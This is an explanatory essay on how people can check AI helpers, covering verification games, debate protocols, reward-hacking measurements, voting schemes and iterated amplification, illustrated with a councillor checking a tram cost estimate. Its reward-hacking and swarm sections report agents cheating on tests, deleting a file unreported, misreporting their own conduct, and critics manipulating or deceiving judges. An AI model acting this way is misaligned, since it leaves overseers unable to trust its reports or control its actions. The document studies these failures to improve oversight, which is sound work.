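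Zhu and colleagues also used models as judges to measure how useful other models' explanations were. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judge could tell without the explanation, and averaged the judge's accuracy across the groups. A judge that accepts every answer therefore scores 50 percent, even if the model it is judging is nearly always right. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, mainly because their explanations for wrong answers were convincing. Changing the style of the explanations didn't help, but adding outside information did, such as inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

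*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found something similar when people checked AI answers about a document. AI-written explanations made people faster but more trusting, and they caught fewer wrong answers. Relevant passages from the document were a better compromise for simple checks, but the whole document may be best for complicated ones. So the councillor should ask the AI for page references rather than reasons.

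Experts can miss errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its ratings, experts caught 44 percent of them and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. In the earlier example of the analyst, delegating was worthwhile only if the analyst caught almost 60 percent of the errors.

An asker who has both a quick check and a thorough one doesn't need to use the thorough one every time. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies rules that use the score from a weak check to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it or run a strong check. The analyst might accept an estimate that is close to what the existing trams cost, reject one that is ten times higher, and spend fifteen minutes checking anything in between. The danger is a wrong answer that looks ordinary, which is the kind of mistake a strong helper is most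 likely to make.

### Helpers that aim at the check

Besides making honest mistakes, a helper can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is hard to measure because the people and models looking for it can miss it. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can tell for certain when an agent has used one.

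Current models differ enormously in how often they do this. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the share of test runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, including these four:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
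| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

For the same test, the news site InternetUA (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, so anyone who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

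Even the lowest rate adds up. If an asker hands over 100 tasks like these, and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

At 8 percent, the asker reaches the same risk after about ten tasks. Real tasks may have more or fewer loopholes than Gray Swan's scenarios.

Asking the helper whether it cheated is an unreliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden code within certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 percent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it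 as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

The wording of a task can encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see, and 33 percent cheated in the first round. An asker can therefore keep some of the tests hidden, for the same reason that Freivalds's asker tosses the coins after the helper has answered. Before publishing a result, AISI also reads the record of what the model did, which takes time but can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the finished work.

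Once the estimate arrives, the councillor can pick three figures at random and look them up on the pages the AI cites. This takes a few minutes and has a good chance of exposing an estimate that is largely made up. It won't show that the AI left out the cost of enlarging the depot, because a missing figure has no page to look up. To find that omission, the councillor needs somebody who knows what a complete estimate contains.

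## Using a second helper to test the first

The councillor can ask a second AI what the estimate leaves out. Suppose it replies that the estimate omits the cost of enlarging the depot. The first AI answers that the depot has room for 40 trams and the design needs only 38. The second AI then points out that the new trams are 45 metres long, according to page 112, while the depot's tracks only fit trams up to 35 metres long. The councillor can look up both lengths in a minute, without knowing how to estimate maintenance costs.

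The councillor doesn't have to trust either AI for this to work. But at least one of them must be willing and able to expose the other's mistakes, and the dispute has to narrow to something the councillor can check.

### Halving a disagreement

The narrowing is easiest to see in a long calculation. Suppose the council has a fund for replacing trams, and a fixed rule gives each week's balance from the previous week's. Helper A says the fund will hold 4.1 million after 1,000 weeks, and helper B says 3.6 million. The asker has time to work out only one week.

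It therefore asks both helpers for the balance after week 500. If they agree, the dispute must start later, and if they disagree, it must have started by then. Either way the disputed stretch is half as long, and the asker can ask about the middle of what remains. If the helpers first disagree in week 618, the questions go like this:

| Round | Week | Same balance? | Dispute starts between weeks |
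|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | yes | 500 and 1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | no | 500 and 750 |
| 3 | 625 | no | 500 and 625 |
| 4 | 562 | yes | 562 and 625 |
| 5 | 593 | yes | 593 and 625 |
| 6 | 609 | yes | 609 and 625 |
| 7 | 617 | yes | 617 and 625 |
| 8 | 621 | no | 617 and 621 |
| 9 | 619 | no | 617 and 619 |
| 10 | 618 | no | 617 and 618 |

The helpers now agree on the balance after week 617 but disagree on the balance after week 618. The asker works out week 618 and sees who is right. Finding the disputed week among a million would take only 20 rounds.

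A dishonest helper can invent balances, but it has to start from the true one and end with a false one, so somewhere it must step from a true balance to a false one. If the other helper always tells the truth, the halving ends at such a step. The asker doesn't need to know in advance which helper is honest. If both are dishonest, they can agree on false balances and the asker learns nothing.

Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed it in the early 2010s for customers who send the same computation to several cloud companies and can count on at least one being honest. An interactive proof with one prover doesn't need that prover to be honest, but it needs an exact mathematical description of every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about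 single provers fail when some steps depend on human judgement. Competition between two helpers can still work in those cases, because a person can judge the one step they dispute.

The asker can also skip the ten rounds. In a method called cross-examination, A writes out every step, B names one that is wrong, and the asker checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the asker has to read. For a calculation made of s simple yes-or-no operations, it is at most

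log₂ s + 3 bits

If the computation has about a million operations, the asker reads 20 bits to learn which operation B disputes, one bit for the result A claims and two for the inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that every problem two competing helpers can settle efficiently requires only a logarithmic amount of reading. They don't count the effort of understanding what the bits refer to, which may be most of the work for a person.

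### Debate in ordinary language

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions that people can't judge directly. Two agents see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone who wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent attacks the weakest point in what the other has just said instead of listing every advantage of every destination, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway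 through, she loses, because she has given up defending Alaska.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent does best by telling the truth, and developers can train agents by having them debate each other, much as Go programs improved by playing against themselves.

Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version, every problem in PSPACE, the class from the last section, has a judge with modest computing power who reaches the right answer when both sides play perfectly. If Alice gives an answer x and the judge checks it, they can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes?" If Bob can reply with y, they can settle "is there an x that passes whatever y Bob replies?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever", and PSPACE is the set of problems that take this form with a moderate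 number of turns.

A single prover can already convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, so debate isn't more powerful in this sense, but its rules are much simpler. The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say that whether debate works with people has to be tested.

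Their own test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and two agents who could see the whole picture argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. This is a favourable case for debate, because the agents couldn't lie about a pixel and the judge mainly lacked information.

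### When neither helper can find the flaw

Halving worked for the tram fund because the honest helper could calculate the balance after any week. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when the honest side can't answer questions about the middle of an argument. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

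Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and extremely hard to factor. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell which was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

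Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge would probably notice something odd about this argument. The arguments of this kind in the physics debates were harder to spot. To build one, the dishonest debater supports a false answer with a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

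Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks a random sample will probably miss it. A correct argument of the same length looks almost identical, and the opponent can claim that either one has a mistake somewhere. A judge who can't tell them apart will either accept some false arguments or reject some true ones.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely only on arguments short enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions have neither kind of argument behind them. A transport planner who has watched dozens of similar designs may be justifiably sure that a new one will cause delays, but be unable to break that experience into steps a councillor could check.

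### Writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate, from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by requiring debaters to spell out every claim they rely on. It assumes the whole argument can be written as steps a person could judge, however many there are. The debaters then use cross-examination, and a person judges the disputed step.

If the full argument has T steps, each debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even if the other has unlimited computing power, because each written step is either right or wrong and any mistake can be found.

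People don't all judge a step the same way, so the paper also has a version with probabilities. For example, an AI reviewing research on caffeine and learning might predict that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a study. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks a group of people and checks whether their answers are close enough to the prediction.

This version also has to assume that small errors in the predictions don't add up to a different conclusion. Specifically, it assumes that if every prediction is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε. The number of human judgements then grows with K², which saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T. That number can be large even when it doesn't grow. With the constants in the published procedure, people would have to judge the disputed step millions of times even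 when K is 1, so the procedure is a proof of principle rather than a practical method.

The bigger difficulty is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI with shortcuts that a person can't follow. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 steps to explain, the full argument has a million steps. Explaining only the disputed step would cut the total to 2,000, but the opponent would then have to know which step to dispute, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

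One suggestion in that post is to let the opponent set similar problems to which it knows the answer. If a debater claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask about the product. A wrong reply shows that the debater can't answer such questions. This works for only some kinds of problem.

### Betting on where the mistake is

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, lets the debaters explain only part of the argument. It changes what the critic has to do:

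1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one a person can judge.

The estimator can win without finding the mistake. In the RSA-2048 example, it can give "no factor below X" and "no factor above X" a probability of 50 percent each. The argument needs both claims to be true, so it looks weak, and a prover that can't factor the number can't show that either probability is wrong. The estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw in the other's work.

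Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with not much more computing than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can solve the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities don't change the conclusion.

A long chain in which every link matters fails this test. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 independent claims a probability of 99.9 percent, the chance that all are true is

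0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The prover would have to show that 99.9 percent is too low for some claim, which may be impossible. In that case, the judge rejects a correct argument. This is reasonable if accepting a false argument is worse, and it gives the prover a reason to look for an argument with overlapping evidence. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three new co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

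### What the judge couldn't read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mainly short stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer, but Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists several differences that might explain the conflicting results. In the later study, debates lasted as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read the story, which judges in the earlier study could read briefly.

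In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had strong language models debate QuALITY questions about a story before judges who couldn't read it. AI judges answered 76 percent correctly, up from 48 percent without help, and human judges answered 88 percent correctly, up from 60. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried mathematics, programming and logic problems, using weak AI models as judges that could see everything the debaters saw. These judges still tended to do better with debate than with a single adviser, but by a smaller margin, and they didn't consistently do better than when they answered alone.

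These studies don't show exactly how much of the gain came from hiding the story from the judge, but it was probably a large part, because the advantage over a single adviser weakens when the judge can read the story. A debater who quotes a decisive sentence gives the judge information that the judge can use without being good at weighing arguments.

The comparison with a single adviser (consultancy) also needs some care, because researchers in those studies made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes, people's mistakes often happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. It is harder for debate to outperform an adviser that is free to give the answer it believes.

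Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. The adviser chose which answer to propose, and the critic could agree with it. The table shows how often each model solved such problems alone, and how many points a critic added to the judge's score compared with a single adviser. The score weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

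| Task | Helper (alone) | Judge (alone) | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

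The changes of 1.4 and −0.2 points could be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, who only summarised the critic's objections. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an asker can easily check whether both conditions hold by using problems with known answers.

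When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may give the councillor most of the benefit.

### Who judges best

People and weak AI models respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

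That is some evidence for debate, but 57.6 percent isn't far above a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group with an adviser, which left it more room to improve. It is still worth asking judges how confident they are. Among people who read debates, including some who later discussed them in groups, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

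AI judges in the same study were less predictable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 and that of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, from 72.3 to 47.5. One side of each debate had to defend a false claim, whereas the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with a correct answer. A weak judge may do better with a critic that is allowed to find nothing wrong.

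Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side padded its speeches, used jargon, relied on fallacies or exploited first impressions. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it had accused the real culprit.

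The study used only four stories, and Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy, though debate is supposed to allow this. The result shows that judges are vulnerable to unanswered tricks, but a good opponent might undo some of the damage.

### Training the helpers to oppose each other

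Developers often train a model by rewarding it when another model, the judge, approves of its answers, but the model may learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether adding a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model being trained also played the critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win.

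Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell as it learned to manipulate the judge. By 30 percent through training, about nine in ten of its answers included remarks that imitated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near there. Rewarding the solver for answers that were actually correct gave 77.3 percent. Avoiding the later drop matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

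The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. When it could write freely, it wrote at great length and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50 to 150 words. They think this kind of manipulation normally happens without such limits. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help, since it got more reward for objecting. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions. Replies didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' study, perhaps because nobody had trained those critics to win.

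Other results on training debaters to win are more encouraging. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) selected debating strategies only for how often they won, and the judge became more accurate as the strategies improved. The paper calls this relatively weak evidence that the best possible debaters would lead judges to the truth.

The debaters' goals also matter in theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that minimising worst-case losses is a useless goal for the responding debater. In the worst case, its opponent is always right and it loses every round, so a good responder looks no better than a bad one. Measuring each debater against the best it could have done avoids this problem.

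### When the helpers are much stronger

A critic may help a judge who is slightly weaker than the helpers but not one who is far behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has rating E_G at a game and the AI it oversees has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

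A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. But a model's rating at a particular game may rise more slowly or quickly than its general ability. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters, which is encouraging for a weak judge. On another set of questions, more capable models were not much better at either role.

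Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 points above its overseer in general ability and intermediate models could help, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Their estimates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for finding a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for detecting sabotaged code and 9.4 percent for stopping an AI's escape in a role-playing game. All four fall further when the AI is stronger.

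Debate's lead is partly due to the game, because a judge who picks between two answers at random is right half the time. More importantly, 51.7 percent is far too low to rely on for anything serious. The figures come from 2025 models and simple games, so the comparison between games is more informative than the exact rates.

### Shared mistakes and shared interests

Opposition doesn't help if both helpers overlook the same thing. Suppose each AI forgets the depot one time in five. If they forget independently, both do so 4 percent of the time. If the critic forgets it exactly when the original AI does, both do so 20 percent of the time, and asking the critic doesn't help the councillor catch the omission.

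Two copies of the same model are somewhere in between. Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. both used the same model on both sides, and the critics still found real mistakes, so a model can notice in review what it missed while solving. But a copy can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) explains that when models exchange answers over several rounds before voting, their answers become more similar and each further round adds less. A critic should therefore write its objections before it reads the other helper's defence.

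Helpers can also share an interest. The two companies bidding to build the trams have reason to expose each other's hidden costs, but neither will mention that the city might do better with buses. AI debaters could also share an interest, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced ones might work together to deceive the judge. Rewarding one debater when the other loses makes collusion less attractive during training. If the councillor simply asks an AI to criticize the estimate, it has no such reward and loses nothing by approving the estimate.

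The councillor can reduce these risks by choosing a critic from another company and asking it, before showing it the estimate, what a thirty-year maintenance budget should include. If the critic lists the depot and the estimate leaves it out, the councillor has found the omission without a debate. The council's analyst could also delete a large item from an old budget known to be complete and see whether the critic notices.

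## Combining the answers and training on the result

Suppose the councillor ends up with twenty separate answers about the two designs and builds one comparison from them. If each answer has a 95 percent chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The councillor could have the AI answer every question three times and keep the majority answer. At least two of the three are right with probability

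0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275

and all twenty majorities are right with probability 0.99275²⁰, or about 86 percent.

This works only if the three attempts go wrong independently. Suppose that three of the five percentage points of error come from questions that every attempt gets wrong in the same way, perhaps because a table in the design document has a misprint. Asking three times then raises the chance of twenty right answers to only 53 percent, and asking a thousand times can't raise it above 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models similar voting, with an occasional shared failure that changes every voter's error rate at once.

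How votes are passed up a tree can also change the result. Say nine copies of a model vote on whether the new trams fit the depot, and five vote no. Three assistants collect three votes each, and the no votes fall three, one and one. If each assistant reports only its group's majority, the councillor hears two yeses and one no, even though most copies voted no. If the assistants report the counts, the councillor learns that the vote was narrowly against, five to four.

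### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete a far longer task, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle alone only with up to five or six discs.

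Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER keeps making calls for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

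1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99.9 percent, roughly the model's accuracy. With a single call per move, the chance of getting every move right is practically zero. With a lead of two votes it is 35 percent, and with a lead of three it is 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks remain affordable. Assigning more moves to each call raises the cost much faster, because two long answers agree only if every move matches. With the same p, the paper's formulas imply that 1,000 moves per call would roughly double the cost, and 10,000 would multiply it by about 15,000.

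Even here, errors were not fully independent. A few positions confused the model repeatedly, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around a tenth of the time, so MAKER throws away answers that are too long or badly formatted. Discarding them reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues knew how to divide it before they started, and they included the strategy in every call, so the model never had to devise one. A few lines describe the position completely. The strategy also allows only one right move at each point, so a program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the whole puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can follow a known procedure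 reliably. MAKER is strong evidence that they can, but little evidence about tasks where somebody has to invent the procedure. In early trials on multiplying large numbers, agents also proposed ways to divide the problem and voted on them, and Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising.

Voting requires matching answers to count, and there may be none when correct answers can look different. Two correct programs, for example, can differ in every line. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five attempts added only 2.0 percentage points on a set of small Python problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

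### Voters that talk to each other

*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) tested whether voters do better when they discuss a question before deciding. It used copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 arithmetic problems and gave each method about the same number of tokens. Sixteen copies that voted without communicating got 52 percent right. Three methods that let the copies communicate each got 50 percent: four copies debating for four rounds, four sharing a notebook, and a chain of sixteen in which each revised the previous one's answer. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance, but a large benefit from discussion on these problems would have shown up.

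Every copy could see the whole arithmetic problem, so the copies could exchange only opinions. Discussion can help more when each model knows something the others don't, as with the error-code manual in Chu and Shen's experiment. Ferreira tested how many facts a copy could receive and report correctly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded less than half the time once there were about three facts, while a 3-billion-parameter model still succeeded more than half the time with ten. But neither could reliably solve a task that required them to gather scattered facts over several rounds, because their messages grew long and the answer drifted.

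Ferreira also estimates how many independent voters a group of similar copies is worth. If ρ measures how strongly their errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, N copies are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The smaller model had a ρ of 0.58 on arithmetic, so sixteen copies counted as only about 1.6 independent voters, and no number of copies would count as more than 1.7. The larger model was right slightly more often, but its ρ was 0.92, so extra copies added almost nothing. A more capable helper can therefore gain less from voting, because it repeats its mistakes more consistently.

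This formula is somewhat pessimistic because it treats all wrong answers as the same. When Ferreira made the smaller model's answers more random, individual copies were right 47 percent of the time but the vote was right 63 percent, because the wrong answers were scattered over many different numbers. The warning in *DIANOIA* that voting makes errors worse when each attempt is right less than half the time holds for yes-or-no questions, but not necessarily for a question with a thousand possible wrong answers.

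Letting helpers see each other's work can also spread bad behaviour. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed and only code written to fool it could pass. The rules forbade fooling the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

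Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater caused the share of cheating agents to rise from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 percent. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 percent if it showed the cheat as accepted.

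These problems were unusually tempting to cheat on, since honest work could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But cheating has also spread among agents without being planted. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the other 34 problems were marked as solved.

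An asker who wants several opinions should therefore collect them before the helpers can read each other's answers. MAKER's calls had no access to each other's votes, which helped keep their errors independent.

### Finding the answer that spoiled the rest

Suppose one design's running costs come out far higher than the other's, although both use similar trams. The councillor should first check how the answers were combined, since one figure may include inflation while the others don't. If they were combined correctly, somebody has to find out which answer is wrong.

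A record of how the answer came about makes this much easier. OpenAI built a system that summarises short passages of a book, then summarises those summaries, and so on until one summary covers the whole book. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, point out that a person can trace an odd fact back down this tree. One model's summary of Barack Obama's memoir, for instance, abruptly introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. A reader can look for Laura in the summaries one level down, then in the dozen or so below the one that mentions her, and soon reach the passage in the book. The councillor can trace a surprising total the same way, to the running costs, then to wages, then to an assumption about how many drivers each tram needs.

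An asker with several attempts at the same question can look for the point where they diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) has a model compare the evidence at that point instead of counting votes. Suppose seven attempts assume the trams run 300 days a year and two assume 360. The councillor can check the timetable, which may show that the two are right.

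The helpers may also be able to identify what went wrong. *POIROT* (2026) has the agents in a failed team vote on which components caused the failure. It separately counts votes that identify every faulty component but also include some that were not at fault. This is sensible because each component wrongly blamed means redoing good work.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of programming agents, distinguishes errors that an agent later corrects from those that it never corrects and that make the whole attempt fail, so not every error needs a repair. In a chain of answers, an early error can affect everything after it, so Ferreira recommends doing most of the checking near the start, or stopping at regular intervals for several helpers to check the work. This builds on a construction by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to get reliable results from unreliable parts by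 repeatedly taking majorities along the way.

After finding the bad answer, the councillor should ask the question again in a new conversation that doesn't contain that answer, since Vaid's agents copied even rejected work. The councillor then has to redo whatever relied on the old answer. The councillor should also keep looking for errors. If twenty independent answers each have a 95 percent chance of being right, and at least one is wrong, there is a 41 percent chance that another is wrong too.

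### Training the next helper

The councillor may be content with one good comparison, but a developer can use it to train a better helper. Iterated amplification does this over and over. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the idea, summarises the loop in a line. If H is the person and A[n] is the helper after n rounds, then

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the Amplify step, the person and many copies of the helper answer questions together. The Distil step then trains the next helper on their answers.

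The permutation task shows how quickly this can extend a helper's reach. H can look up where a single application of the rule sends an element, so H can work out two or three applications unaided. Once a helper has learned these, H can combine its answers to reach seven:

σ⁷(x) = σ(σ³(σ³(x)))

The next three helpers make it possible to reach 15, 31 and 63 applications. Working out 63 applications without a helper takes 63 look-ups, but with a helper that can work out 31, H needs two questions and one look-up.

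Christiano and colleagues didn't train in separate rounds. They ran four processes at the same time:

1. H and X answer questions together, and the system records every subquestion H asks and every answer H gives.
2. Another model, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions from these records.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

H′ saves H's time, which would be the scarce resource if H were a person. The hand-written program that stood in for H divided the five toy tasks like this:

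| Question | How H divided it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Where does x end up after k applications of a rule? | Ask for half the applications, twice | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition and ask for each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
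| How far is x from y in a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| What do all the entries matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, then add the two sums | 10,000 |

X learned almost as fast as it would have with ordinary training, but used about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI explained at the time that the aim was to match ordinary training with less information, not to beat it.

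X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier ones below them, because the team needed several right answers from X at once. So errors built up from level to level. But X kept training on the easier questions too, and as it improved on those, the answers to harder questions also improved.

H's program also caught some errors that a person who only added up X's answers would pass on. To find the distance from x to y, it asked X for the first point on the path and checked that x really had a link to it. If not, it answered with a question mark. To choose that first point, it took two suggestions and asked which was closer to y, so the team could give a better answer than X's first guess.

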